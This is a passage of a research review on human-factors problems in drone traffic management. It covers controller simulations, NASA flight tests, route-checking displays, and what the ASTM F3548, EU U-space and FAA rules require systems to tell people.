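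The three scenarios contained eight planned conflicts, so the ten controllers faced 80 in total. They prevented most of them, but drones and crewed aircraft lost separation 17 times. In the worst case, an inspection drone came within 46 metres of an ambulance helicopter at almost the same height. On average, controllers had started looking into these 17 conflicts more than two minutes before the aircraft lost separation. A drone flying at 24 knots, the average in the simulation, covers about 1.5 kilometres in two minutes, so the controllers generally had time to move it.

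In *Exploring the Limits of Uncrewed and Crewed Air Traffic Segregation*, Janisch, Wen and colleagues reviewed the recordings to find the main cause of each loss.

| Main cause | Losses |
|---|---|
| Misjudged the distance between the aircraft | 7 |
| Relied on the conflict marking, which ignored height | 4 |
| Was busy with another conflict | 2 |
| Did not know when a crewed aircraft would take off | 1 |
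| Unclear | 3 |

The total of 17 cases depends heavily on the minimum distance. In 12 of them, the aircraft were more than 800 metres apart horizontally, and only four would have broken the 600-metre limit of the first simulation. Nobody had yet set an official minimum between small drones and crewed aircraft. The controllers' high ratings of their own safety performance are more worrying, because they suggest that the controllers did not realise how often they had broken the limit they were given.

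### Was active control to blame?

Seven of the ten controllers mainly steered individual drones. Janisch and colleagues report that the three who used passive control had no losses. The later dissertation attributes one loss to a controller it classes as passive, but it still finds that active controllers struggled the most. With only three people in the passive group, reclassifying one changes the comparison considerably. The controllers also chose their own strategies, so the passive ones may simply have been more cautious.

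Another reason for doubt is that the software's unexpected rerouting probably did not cause four of the losses of separation. In one scenario, four controllers each had a loss between a light aircraft and an inspection drone at exactly the same distance, 852.17 metres. They could not direct the light aircraft, so the identical figures suggest that none of them had changed the drone's path either. They may have seen that the paths did not cross and assumed that the gap was wide enough. Steering could still have contributed by taking up their attention.

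One active controller had no losses, so steering drones safely is possible. However, that controller used the display an average of 390 times per run, or about once every 2.3 seconds, while the passive controller with one loss used it 74 times per run. A tower controller could not keep up the faster pace while also talking to pilots and watching a runway.

### Why controllers' habits fitted the software badly

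A controller tells the pilot of one aircraft what to do, and the pilot reads the instruction back to confirm it. A geofence applies to every drone and specifies only where drones must not go. If a controller closes two squares to send a drone behind a departing aircraft, the software may route the drone in front if that way is shorter, because it has no information about the controller's intent. Closing a small area leaves the software more ways around, so the drone's route is harder to predict.

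The commands in the third simulation did not solve this. Controllers could make a drone wait and then continue, which helped them time a runway crossing. But they were trying to manage drones like crewed aircraft, and they could not give a drone a heading, the instruction they would normally rely on most.

They also changed geofences far more often than airspace managers normally change airspace. On average they made 37 changes in 15 minutes, or one every 24 seconds. A comparable concept for en-route traffic allows at least 20 minutes between changes. Every closure made to solve a problem could also reroute drones that the controller was not watching, which gave the controller more to check.

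Janisch recommends letting controllers specify how long a closure will last and which drone it applies to. The software could then hold a drone for a minute instead of sending it on a detour. Controllers had been trying to hold drones by boxing them in. A preview like the one a participant in Zou's experiment wanted could show controllers the new routes of all affected drones before they close the area.

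### Fixed routes, flight rules and better displays

Janisch also suggests permanently separating drones from the standard routes of crewed aircraft. This could prevent many conflicts, since 12 of the 17 losses involved airliners or light aircraft, which mostly follow published routes. The other five involved ambulance helicopters, which fly straight to wherever they are needed. However, drones would have to take longer routes. The direct route between a hospital in The Hague and one in Rotterdam, for example, crosses the airport's final approach. As a compromise, the controllers in the Valencia simulation proposed letting drones fly closer to the runway at quiet times and closing the airspace on a schedule as traffic increased.

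Flight rules for drones would make the remaining encounters easier to predict. If drones always passed behind crewed aircraft, for example, a controller would not have to guess which way the software would send them. Such rules would also need an official minimum distance. The UTM software in these simulations never avoided crewed aircraft automatically, and software that did would leave fewer conflicts for the controller. Janisch and colleagues suggest that such software might even activate the geofences itself.

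Showing controllers the reasons for the software's routes might make them less inclined to intervene, as the researchers hope, but it would probably not have prevented most of the losses in the third simulation. Eleven of the 17 happened because controllers misjudged distance or relied on a tool that ignored height. The display drew a circle around each crewed aircraft to show the minimum distance, but the recordings do not show whether controllers used it. An alert that covered both distance and height would address those errors more directly than an explanation of the route.

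### Should someone else manage the airspace?

Nine of the ten controllers in the third simulation thought the task required an additional airspace manager. Another AURA team had already tried adding one in October 2022. *On the Impact of UAS Contingencies on ATC Operations in Shared Airspace*, by Teutsch, Petersen and colleagues, describes these earlier simulations by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR and its German counterpart DLR. They used a realistic tower simulator of Rotterdam airport with a full view from the windows. A tower controller and an approach controller handled about 29 arrivals and departures an hour, while a third person, the "DAR Manager", dealt with the drone airspace.

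The simulations focused on drones that suddenly needed more airspace. In one scenario, a drone broke down while inspecting the runway. In another, an air taxi had to land at the airport because a passenger fell ill. The manager received the request, previewed the proposed airspace on a map and could change its size or timing. The manager then discussed the proposal with the controllers, who moved crewed aircraft out of the way before the airspace opened to drones.

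On average, controllers reported slightly better situation awareness and a slightly lower workload with the manager. The approach controller, who had the heavier workload, also felt that the manager improved safety. No run had a loss of separation, with or without the manager.

These results support a separate role, but they do not show how much of the benefit came from the extra person. In the runs without a manager, drone operators had to telephone the controllers, while the runs with a manager also had the new display. The two kinds of run took place on different days, and the researchers could not balance their order. Practice or the display could explain some of the improvement.

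The manager also needed one to two minutes to assess and discuss a request, and the controllers needed a few more minutes to prepare. This delay is acceptable for a planned closure but not for a drone that has already left its permitted area. For emergencies, Teutsch and colleagues recommend that the system alert the affected controllers immediately.

The NLR design hid drones from the tower and approach controllers, which removed the temptation to steer them. The manager could see the drones, but the controllers saw only the areas reserved for them. Controllers complained that they did not know what a drone in trouble would do or whether it would stay inside its area. This made the approach controller less confident, even with a manager. It might be better to hide drones that are following their plans but show the controllers any drone in an emergency and where it is trying to land.

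## What did flight tests show about the information drone operators need?

When someone closes airspace to drones, operators have to find out about the closure and move their aircraft out of the area. NASA tried this with real flight crews between 2015 and 2019 in five tests, the first over open fields and the last among city buildings. The software usually exchanged plans correctly, but crews often received too many messages, could not tell what a message required them to do, or had to finish by hand tasks the software had started.

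### From open fields to city centres

*Human-system interaction issues and proposed solutions to promote successful maturation* (Wolter, Martin and Jobe, 2020) reviews the surveys, group discussions and observations from the last four tests. In the first test, NASA only talked to crews informally.

| Test | Setting | Flights that produced data | Survey responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | Open land without people or buildings | More than 100 | None |
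| 2016 | One sparsely populated site near Reno, Nevada | 36 | 72 |
| 2017 | Six sites with few buildings | More than 270 | 141 |
| 2018 | Several sites, more demanding tests | More than 800 | 274 |
| 2019 | Reno and Corpus Christi, Texas, among city buildings | More than 700, many simulated | 149 |

Johnson's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM) TCL 4* reports that 35 organisations took part in the last test. Seven companies acted as service suppliers, including AirMap, ANRA Technologies, Collins Aerospace and Uber. Unmanned Airspace's *NASA publishes research findings of high-density, urban UTM trials* lists six drone operators, including Uber Elevate, Drone America and Utah State University.

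NASA gave the two cities five scenarios:

- a storm closes part of the airspace;
- an emergency at a concert brings in police and news drones;
- drones fly near an active airport, and a light aircraft crosses one drone's planned airspace;
- a drone with a low battery has to land, and many others later lose their radio link or navigation;
- traffic builds up over a suburb until drones have to share airspace, and then one supplier's system fails.

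*Small Unmanned Aircraft System Off-Nominal Operations Reporting System* (Jung, Rios and colleagues, 2020) reports that real drones made 352 of the flights. Only participants could use the airspace, and observers on the ground watched any drone that its operator could not see. Crews could therefore make mistakes safely, but they had help that a delivery company might not have.

### Too many messages, with too little in each

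Crews followed the traffic on a supplier's screen, which showed messages about their own flight, other flights, conflicts, closed airspace and emergencies. It also relayed negotiations between operators. If two plans overlapped, one operator could ask the other to change its plan or to agree to an "intersection", in which both drones used the same airspace and stayed apart by other means, such as onboard sensors.

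One participant in the 2019 test counted "over 80 negotiations". They received little information about each one, but thought more detail would have been too much. Crews sometimes ignored messages that looked like duplicates, and missed others because newer messages covered them.

Individual messages could also be too short to use. At one site in 2019, the operators had learned to run a fleet of drones but had no pilot training. They did not always understand alerts of two or three words, especially those with UTM jargon, and had no time to look anything up. Even when they understood an alert, they did not always know what they could do about it or how safe each option was. Earlier crews had coped better because their pilots could rely on aviation experience, and many had helped to develop the software.

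A crew can receive too many messages and still lack the information it needs. A newcomer would learn almost nothing from "UVR active", for example, which uses NASA's abbreviation for a temporary closure. "Airspace closes in two minutes; your drone is inside" is longer but could save the crew from opening three other messages. In *Studying human-system interaction with the UTM system*, Martin, Mercer and colleagues recommend filtering messages by how critical they are.

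Crews rated their own situation awareness on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings tended to rise slightly from 2016 to 2019 as the displays improved. Their confidence in the accuracy of the information was lower in 2019 than in 2017, and observers often saw them seek a second opinion. Neither trend is strong evidence about the displays, because the questions, crews and scenarios changed between tests, and the 2019 figure for situation awareness is based on only 14 responses. The two trends are compatible, since a crew can have a better picture of the traffic but less time to check it.

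### Work left between the automated steps

Some operators measured height above the ground, some above sea level, and others above WGS84, the model of the Earth's shape that GPS uses. If a test site is 1,300 metres above sea level, a drone 80 metres above the ground is 1,380 metres above sea level, so software that confuses the two measurements can reject a safe plan or accept a dangerous one. When the system unexpectedly rejected a plan because of a height conflict, crews usually had to sort it out by voice, which UTM was supposed to make unnecessary.

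Crews also had to transfer information between devices. In Texas, an operator updated a flight plan on the supplier's website but did not send the change to the iPad that controlled the drone. The drone flew the old route, towards a waypoint that was not in the new plan, and the system labelled it "rogue". The system could apply this label when a drone flew outside the airspace or times in its plan, sometimes after a milder "nonconforming" warning.

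Jung and colleagues collected 116 reports of unusual events, 45 of which described the event well enough to analyse. Nineteen of those 45 concerned simulated losses of the radio link. The others show how many different problems could lie behind the same warning:

- A drone went rogue after hovering for eight minutes as the test required. The supplier's software had no way to schedule a hover, so the drone missed the time slot for the next part of its route.
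- A crew's iPad came unplugged, and the screen showed the drone as nonconforming until someone plugged it back in.
- A GPS position shifted by three to five feet, and the drone went rogue.
- An emergency flight received an alert, and the crew put the drone into a holding pattern. They then tried to bring it back, but the controller was hot and responding slowly. The new plan expired and the drone resumed its original mission.

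The label "rogue" covers both a drone a few feet off its path and one that does not respond to its crew. Other operators need to know which it is, because the first calls for little more than a glance, while the second may require everyone nearby to move.

In several of the simulated radio failures, crews reported learning of the problem by radio and being told to land at the nearest safe place. That worked well in the test, but competing delivery companies may not share a radio channel or have anyone to give such an instruction. The software would then have to warn crews of the problem and tell them where they could land safely.

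### Rules made up on the spot

A crew with a failing drone could land it immediately, fly it straight back or retrace the outward route. If the crew flew it back, they could also file a new plan for the return or leave the old one in place. There was no standard procedure, and other operators could not predict which option a crew would choose. Crews had time to decide in simple tests, but in the city there were more obstacles, more drones and less time.

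Some participants made their own rules, including one crew that had arranged to "always decline re-plan negotiation requests and always accept intersection requests". Rios, Homola and colleagues (2020), in *Strategic Deconfliction Performance*, found similar shortcuts in suppliers' software, such as refusing every negotiation that involved a real drone. These rules save time, but if a supplier agrees to every intersection, the operator may not know that another drone will share the airspace and that sensors or people now have to keep the two apart.

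Of the 327 normal flights that Rios and colleagues analysed, 185 shared airspace with at least one other flight under such an agreement. Another 16, all simulated, overlapped in eight pairs without an agreement. The system therefore just met NASA's minimum, which required 95% of flights to have no unresolved conflict, but missed the target of 100%. In seven of the eight pairs, the same supplier managed both drones. Rios and colleagues suspect that some suppliers checked new plans against other companies' flights but not against their own. An operator could easily assume that flights managed by the same supplier were the safest.

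### A closure with two minutes' warning

Rios and colleagues describe a run in the city that shows how a single missing update can cause wider problems. Organisers had planned a temporary closure so that a drone could assist in a mock public safety incident. Operators were supposed to get at least five minutes' notice of the closure but received about two.

| | 5b04, a real drone allowed into the closed area | cc5c, a simulated drone that had to stay out | 8b95, a real drone that had to stay out |
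|---|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | Took off on a plan that overlapped cc5c's, without an agreement | Was already flying; its supplier had probably refused to share airspace | Was already flying; had agreed to share airspace with 5b04 |
| What the closure message meant for it | It could enter | It had to get out | It had to get out, but could not land without crossing the closed area |
| What it did | Flew to the incident without updating its plan, so its supplier marked it rogue | Descended through 5b04's planned airspace to land, without an agreement | Declared an emergency ten seconds after the closure began, filed a new plan and agreed with 5b04 to cross its airspace |

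The plan for 5b04 still reserved airspace that the drone had left, and it did not show where the drone had gone. An operator trying to avoid the drone would have needed its live position as well as its plan. Meanwhile, cc5c had no permitted way out, so a warning that it was breaking the rules would not have helped its operator, who needed a safe exit.

The operator of 8b95 managed better because everyone else learned from the emergency declaration and the new agreement what the drone was about to do. Rios and colleagues rightly count this as a success for the system, although declaring an emergency is a drastic way to deal with a routine closure. They worked from the messages that the systems exchanged, so they could not establish what each crew had noticed on its screen.

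Reports from other Reno flights show how much timing mattered. One pilot saw a closure, followed the prepared contingency plan and landed safely away from it. Another crew did not notice that their drone was inside a closure until it was climbing to 150 feet after launch.

In the test, 64 ordinary flights overlapped with newly announced priority flights or with flights allowed into a closure. By the time the priority or permitted flights took off, 49 of the 64 no longer conflicted with them. NASA classed the result as inconclusive because crews rarely received the planned five minutes. The crews also knew that a priority flight would appear at some point, which a working fleet operator would not know.

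### Two displays for checking routes before take-off

Operators can avoid some of these decisions by finding problems before a drone takes off. In 2023, *Developing and testing two interfaces for Supplemental Data Service Provider (SDSP) tools*, by Feldman, Martin and colleagues, compared two displays designed for this. Both warned about low batteries, nearby buildings and trees, people below the route, weak GPS and radio interference.

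The first, SDSP-CD, was a dashboard that listed every drone's alerts above a map. The second, HATIS, focused on one drone at a time and let users drag its route to a new position. Eight human-factors specialists from NASA and eight people who had experience flying drones used both. After training, they examined four simulated drones on a wildlife survey and four delivering packages. They had to identify each drone's alerts, find hazards on the map and judge whether the batteries would last.

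| | SDSP-CD | HATIS |
|---|---|---|
| Average usability score out of 100 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| Simple questions answered correctly | 91% | 93% |
| Meaning of a yellow alert | Slightly over the limit; change the route | Close to the limit; route acceptable |
| Battery threshold | 25% | 15% |
| Clicks needed to count all alerts | None | At least six |

Both displays had average usability scores above 69, which Feldman and colleagues treat as good. HATIS made it easier to find where on a route a drone would come too close to an obstacle, while SDSP-CD made it easier to see which drones would fly over people. In the delivery scenario, everyone using SDSP-CD correctly identified the alerts for one drone, but only half of those using HATIS did.

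The two meanings of yellow could cause mistakes. A drone expected to finish its flight with 20% of its battery left would be below the limit on one display and above it on the other, so an operator who moved between the displays might launch a drone that needed a new route. SDSP-CD also turned an alert blue when someone selected it, which hid whether it had been red or yellow and led people to miscount the alerts.

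Participants could usually find a problem but wanted more help fixing it. With HATIS, some dragged a route around at random until the software accepted it. They worried that a better route for one drone could create a problem for another, and one participant suggested that the software offer a few routes to choose from.

The study does not show how well either display would work during a flight. Participants did not face a storm or sudden closure, and the researchers trained them until they could use each display. HATIS also ran slowly over a remote connection, and its GPS service stopped working partway through the study. The small difference in scores is therefore a poor reason to prefer one display over the other.

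### What has shared airspace around Dallas shown?

Delivery companies have since begun to exchange plans as part of their daily work. According to Wing, the first American drone operations to share airspace through UTM took place in June 2024, in a demonstration it held with ANRA Technologies and Manna Air Delivery. The FAA (2024) announced on 30 July that it had authorised Zipline and Wing to deliver packages in the same airspace around Dallas, beyond the sight of their pilots.

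Wing and another delivery company, Flytrex, now also share airspace there. Their systems exchange flight plans in a standard format developed since NASA's tests, and adjust routes without manual coordination between the two companies. In June 2026, the companies reported thousands of automatically deconflicted flights a month and no airspace conflicts, according to Unmanned Airspace. Flytrex told DRONELIFE (2026) that the wider programme had 17 service providers and operators in January.

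This is good evidence that software can take over the routine negotiations that burdened NASA's crews, but much weaker evidence about the people who run the fleets. No human-factors data from the Dallas operations have been found, although the companies may have some. A month without conflicts could mean that supervisors had little to do, or that they dealt with many rejected plans and false warnings before they caused problems.

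The companies could settle much of this by publishing how many alerts each supervisor receives per hour, how often people change a route themselves, and how long they take to respond to a sudden closure. The response times would be the most useful, because NASA's crews had the most trouble when a plan had to change in flight.

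## What do drone traffic rules and standards require systems to tell people?

The rules and standards for drone traffic specify in detail what one company's software must send to another's, but are much less specific about what people must see. Most messages must reach the drone operator, but the operator may be a company whose software can often receive them on its behalf. European guidance does the most to ensure that a person notices them. It also recommends giving the reason when a service supplier refuses a flight, but makes no such recommendation for when the supplier changes or withdraws a flight it has already approved.

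### What an operational intent contains

Suppliers in NASA's tests handled each other's plans in different ways. ASTM, an international standards organisation, has since set common rules in its *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), usually called F3548. Compliance is voluntary unless a regulator requires it. The rules cover planning ahead but not last-minute avoidance, and they deal with crewed aircraft only where someone has reserved airspace for them.

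Under F3548, each volume of airspace in an operational intent has horizontal boundaries, lower and upper altitude limits, and start and end times. The start time is the earliest the drone might enter the volume, and the end time is the latest it might leave. A delivery flight might have a chain of overlapping volumes along its route, while a drone inspecting a building might have one large volume for the whole flight.

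The volumes have to be large enough to allow for the drone's errors. Sideways errors can come from defining the path, following it and measuring the drone's position. If these errors are independent and have standard deviations of 1, 4 and 3 metres, their combined standard deviation is

√(1² + 4² + 3²) = 5.1 metres

A corridor extending two standard deviations to each side would be about 20 metres wide. It would contain the drone about 95% of the time if the errors followed a normal distribution.

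Other suppliers don't need to know how accurately the drone flies, because its volumes already allow for that. This works for software, but a person who sees a large volume cannot tell whether it is large because the drone navigates badly, the wind is uncertain or the operator wants to use the whole area. The definition of an operational intent also leaves out the purpose of the flight.

In F3548, unlike in air traffic control, two plans "conflict" if any of their volumes share a point in space and overlap in time, even if the drones would never come close. To find conflicts, a supplier checks a shared directory that records roughly where each plan is and which supplier manages it, then gets the details from that supplier. ASTM estimates that settling conflicts before flight makes mid-air collisions about 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The benefit depends mainly on how many operators take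 part and how often drones depart from their plans.

### The five states of a flight

Every operational intent is in one of five states, which determine what suppliers share about it.

| State | Meaning | What other suppliers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The supplier has checked the plan and found no forbidden conflict | The planned volumes |
| Activated | The operator has announced the start of the flight | The planned volumes |
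| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its plan but may return to it | The planned volumes, where else the drone may go and, if available, its position |
| Contingent | The drone can no longer follow its plan | Where the drone may go and, if available, its position |
| Ended | The operator no longer needs the airspace | Nothing, because the supplier deletes the plan |

A supplier that monitors conformance marks a flight as nonconforming if the drone leaves its volumes or if position reports stop for too long. It also does so if the operator tries to start the plan early, late or from the wrong place. Operators can also use their own approved method to detect nonconformance. For example, someone inspecting the inside of a transmission tower, where radio signals may not get through, could watch the drone and report any problem.

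If the drone does not return to its plan within a set time, the flight automatically becomes contingent. The operator's staff or software can also declare the flight contingent before then. A contingent flight can only end, not return to the activated state.

These rules improve on the label "rogue" from NASA's tests because other operators can now see whether a drone may recover and where it might go. But a drone with a small GPS error and one completely out of control could both still be labeled "nonconforming" at first. The standard describes sharing the drone's position and possible whereabouts, but not the cause of the problem.

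Suppliers with flights nearby receive notice of the change. The people or software running those flights then decide whether to replan or avoid the drone. F3548 does not specify what form notices to users must take, because operators work in different ways. A notice can be an on-screen message, a text message, an email or a message between systems. If the notice is a message between systems, a supplier can comply without any person learning of the problem.

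### Priority and closed airspace

Regulators decide which flights have priority. Under F3548, an operator planning a lower-priority flight must avoid higher-priority ones. When two flights have the same priority, the regulator decides whether their plans may overlap. If they may not overlap, the flight planned first keeps its airspace. If they may, both operators' staff or software receive a notice.

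A closure is one kind of "constraint", a volume of airspace with start and end times that can restrict flights or only provide information. The supplier has to pass the constraint on, but the people running the flight are responsible for complying with it.

A new priority flight can also conflict with a plan a supplier has already accepted. The supplier managing the older plan must then notify the operator's staff or automation, according to a requirement quoted in FAA's *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024), which the agency uses to review drone traffic services. The notice must arrive within a fixed number of seconds 95% of the time.

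F3548 does not prescribe how to resolve a conflict, to leave room for innovation. In February 2023, ASTM began a revision due to cover priority and preemption, negotiation between operators, and fairness (ASTM, 2023). ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active.

### Who must receive each message in Europe?

The main European law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021), has applied since January 2023 and covers drone flights in the areas that countries designate as U-space. Service providers there must identify drones, inform operators about airspace limits and other traffic, and authorise each flight. Countries can also require weather information and conformance monitoring.

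The regulation sets few time limits. *Easy Access Rules for U-space* (2024) combines the law with more detailed guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The guidance is not binding, so suppliers can comply with the law in other ways.

| Message | Recipient | Time allowed | Reason or cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight request accepted or refused | The operator | No figure | Guidance recommends one for a refusal |
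| Permission to start, or a refusal | The operator | "Without unjustified delay"; guidance suggests 5 seconds, 95% of the time | Guidance recommends one for a refusal |
| Change to an approved flight | The operator | No figure, but guidance treats it as needing immediate awareness | Not required |
| Unplanned change to the airspace | The operator | Guidance suggests 5 seconds | Not required |
| Other aircraft nearby | The operator | National authority sets the update rate | Not required |
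| Drone outside its authorisation, where conformance monitoring applies | Its operator, operators nearby, other suppliers and air traffic control | No figure in the regulation | Not required by the regulation |
| Failing service | Operators, other suppliers and, when necessary, air traffic control | Guidance suggests 30 seconds | Not required |

The regulation does not require any of these messages to go to a particular person at the operator, such as the remote pilot or whoever is watching the fleet. It also does not create a role like the UTM supervisor the Delft researchers had in mind. A supervisor who works for air traffic control would receive some of the alerts. National authorities can also give other authorised people access to traffic data, but the regulation does not specify what a supervisor's screen should show.

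EASA's guidance comes closest to requiring that a person notices the information. Suppliers should identify what operators need to know immediately and make it hard to miss. Examples include changes to the airspace or an authorisation, failing services, nearby emergencies, approaching crewed aircraft and drones that are breaking the rules. The guidance suggests flashing signals, sounds or speech, telephone calls, and text messages with vibration, and recommends using more than one of these. Operators need these alerts even if the supplier connects directly to their software. Suppliers should avoid distracting operators unnecessarily, but the guidance sets no limit on the number of alerts.

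Two other recommendations address the duplicate messages and mismatched heights that caused problems for NASA's crews. Suppliers should deliver each piece of traffic information exactly once and exchange heights measured from the same model of the Earth.

### A medical drone crosses a parcel flight

Suppose a parcel company and a hospital in a European city use different suppliers, both of which follow F3548. The parcel company has permission to fly over part of a park between 60 and 90 metres, from 14:05 to 14:07. The hospital now wants to send a medical drone over the same part of the park between 80 and 110 metres, from 14:06:30 to 14:07:30.

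The plans conflict because they overlap by 10 metres in height for 30 seconds. If the drones flew at exactly 75 and 95 metres, they would still pass 20 metres apart.

1. The hospital sends its request and marks the flight as a special operation, a category in European flight rules that includes medical flights. Either a dispatcher or software can do this. The request form has no separate field for the cargo or how urgent it is.
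2. The hospital's supplier finds the parcel flight in the shared directory and fetches its volumes from the parcel company's supplier. No person needs to be involved.
3. The medical flight takes priority. European law requires suppliers to favour special operations when they process requests, and the guidance adds that they should change or withdraw an ordinary flight that is in the way. According to the FAA matrix, a supplier should modify only plans that it created, so the parcel company's supplier has to make the change. The law requires suppliers to agree on how to settle conflicts, but leaves the details to them.
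4. The hospital's supplier reports that it has accepted the request and gives the limits within which the drone must stay. The dispatcher may learn of the decision here, but the supplier does not have to mention the parcel flight.
5. The parcel company's supplier learns of the new plan and sends a notice of the conflict. Under F3548, the notice can go to the parcel company's software alone.
6. The parcel company's supplier changes or withdraws the authorisation and must inform the company. If the supplier follows the European guidance, it also draws attention to the change and asks the company to acknowledge it. This is the first point at which a person at the parcel company should learn of the change, although software might acknowledge it instead. The supplier does not have to give a reason.
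7. If the parcel drone is still on the ground and the company tries to start the withdrawn flight, the supplier refuses. At this point it should give a reason. If the drone is already flying, the company must follow the changed authorisation or request a new one. The supplier can suggest another route but cannot order the drone to hold or climb.
8. Once the medical drone is close enough to matter, the parcel company receives its position, speed, direction and any emergency status. This information does not have to include the purpose of the flight.

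A parcel company may therefore get a reason if its drone is on the ground, but may not get one if the drone is in the air, when the company has less time to work out what happened.

Software can often resolve such a conflict without a stated reason, for example by delaying the parcel flight by just over two and a half minutes or keeping the drone's volume below 80 metres. But a fleet manager might want to know whether the cause is a single medical delivery or the start of a larger emergency that will close the area for the afternoon. A short explanation could help them decide whether to delay one parcel or move the whole operation.

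The reason might also reveal a mistake. The supplier identifies priority flights from what the operator enters in the request. If the hospital had marked a routine office delivery as a special operation, the parcel company would have grounds to complain. European guidance recommends keeping authorisation records for five years, which would help an investigator but not a fleet manager with a drone in the air.

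### What is still undecided in the United States?

The FAA's UTM concept describes how suppliers should exchange plans and pass on restrictions, but as a concept it is not binding. The agency has been reviewing individual services instead. Its matrix calls for immediate alerts when a service fails and an indication when it is working normally, which the controller at Zurich did not have for his conflict alert.

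Suppliers must also explain whether alerts about failures go to the operator, the aircraft or another system, and how quickly and reliably they arrive. They should notify an operator whose drones depart from their plans too often overall. That notice has to include the period it covers and how well the operator met each requirement. It comes after the flights, so it does not help anyone respond to a drone in the air. The FAA treats all these criteria as guidance and lets suppliers propose alternatives.

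In August 2025 the FAA proposed two sets of rules that would replace much of this case-by-case approval: Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight, and Part 146, for companies that provide traffic services and other automated data to operators. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reports that the agency submitted the final Part 108 rule for federal review on 10 July 2026 without making its contents public.

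An executive order set a deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final rule (DroneXL, 2026), and Congress set one of 7 December. The FAA missed both, and the rule was still under review on the morning of 8 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). A drone industry association has called for both parts to be published. Until the final text appears, nobody outside the government can know what it will require systems to tell people.

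The most disputed proposal would, in some circumstances, require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, for the controlled airspace around busier airports, and for the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on the issue in January 2026, and DroneXL blames the delay on this issue.

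Pilots can only give way to drones they know about, and small drones are hard to see from a cockpit. The FAA's concept lets pilots choose whether to take part in UTM. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast their position. The drone would then have to give way, which would require sensors good enough to find aircraft that send no signal. According to Ryan, a Government Accountability Office report also found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

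### Data for machines and information for people

Regulators can automatically test how machines exchange information. InterUSS publishes results from software that checks, for example, whether a flight can move from accepted to activated and whether the system blocks forbidden changes. The FAA requires a test report from suppliers that detect conflicts or monitor conformance. In its matrix, the FAA also asks for data on how fast and reliably alerts arrive, but it includes no criterion for whether a person notices or understands them.

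The six kinds of information that a person might want about automated traffic receive very different treatment.

| Kind of information | What the rules and standards provide |
|---|---|
| The plan | F3548 sets a common format for suppliers to exchange |
| The intention behind it | European requests identify special operations but have no general field for a flight's purpose |
| The constraints | European suppliers must inform operators of airspace limits |
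| The reasons | European guidance recommends them for refusals but not for changes to approved flights |
| The uncertainty | F3548 includes it in the size and timing of each volume but does not show it separately |
| The system's own health | The FAA matrix and European guidance both call for reports of failing services |

The standards therefore require the most information about the plan, which software needs to detect conflicts, and the least about intentions and reasons. People in the Delft experiments mostly wanted to know how close a drone would come to crewed aircraft. European traffic information includes the positions, speeds and directions needed to calculate this distance, but suppliers do not have to show it.

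The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has also published UTM standards in its 23629 series. Part 5 covers the structure of the services, and part 12 covers suppliers' responsibilities for safety, security, compliance monitoring and data protection, according to ISO (2022). A separate standard covers operators' procedures. Parts 5 and 12 mainly concern how suppliers organise and provide their services, so they are unlikely to specify what an operator's screen should show.

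### Is it too early to regulate displays?

The NASA and Delft researchers recommended that displays filter messages by how critical they are and show the system's goals and the closest point of approach, but none of these texts makes any of this binding.

Regulators have good reasons to wait before requiring a particular screen layout. Operators differ widely, and a screen designed for one pilot inspecting a bridge may be useless to someone watching fifty delivery drones. Many of the experiments had a few dozen participants or fewer, and some of the most detailed ones used students and university staff. If a regulator required a layout now, companies might have to keep it even after better evidence appeared.

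The industry has similarly argued for developing standards in stages. In an interview published by Wing (2020), a leader of the F3548 working group described a "crawl, walk, run" approach, in which the group would begin with basic coordination and airspace constraints and later add priority flights, crewed aircraft and negotiation. This made it easier to agree on a first version, but delayed work on the situations in which people most need an explanation.

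Drone Alliance Europe (2023), an industry group, objected to a short time limit in EASA's draft guidance for the service that distributes airspace data. It wanted a limit of at least 10 to 30 seconds, to allow for different communications systems. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 75 metres in five seconds and 450 metres in thirty, so the limit could determine whether it stops before a closed area or enters it.

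Yellow had two meanings on the route-checking displays that NASA compared, which suggests that waiting to set standards has drawbacks too. A regulator could standardise what colours mean without deciding where everything goes on the screen.

It could also standardise the content of important messages. A notice that a supplier has changed an approved flight could state what changed, why, and what the drone must do by when. The parcel company's supplier would already know that a higher-priority flight had caused the conflict, so it could easily add the words "priority flight", which would not reveal any patient's details.

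Requiring every such message to reach a person would be harder to justify. If one person supervised fifty drones and each received one change an hour, they would get a message every 72 seconds on average, even if software had already handled the change. A better rule might require software to alert a person only when it could not find a safe new plan within a set time, and to keep the reason for every other change available on request. Regulators would need trials with realistic traffic to choose that time limit, because an alert is of little use once no safe options remain.

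## What do aviation regulators require an AI system to explain?

EASA has set out in detail what AI software should explain to a controller, but almost all of this material is still guidance or draft. The main European regulation on air traffic management, 2017/373, covers matters such as fatigue and stress. It sets no human-factors requirements for the design of controllers' equipment, as EASA acknowledged in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. A provider that changes its equipment must assess the effect on safety, including the people involved, but the regulation does not specify what controllers' screens should show.

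| Text | Status in late 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law since August 2024, with obligations phased in | AI in general; also amends the EU's basic aviation law |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, published March 2024 | Machine learning that assists people or works with them |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Draft, published November 2025 | Trustworthy AI in aviation |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 | Adds advanced automation and more kinds of AI |
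| Industry standard ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | How to develop and check machine-learning systems |

EASA already applies the guidance in its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, so a company may have to meet an objective that is not in any general rule.

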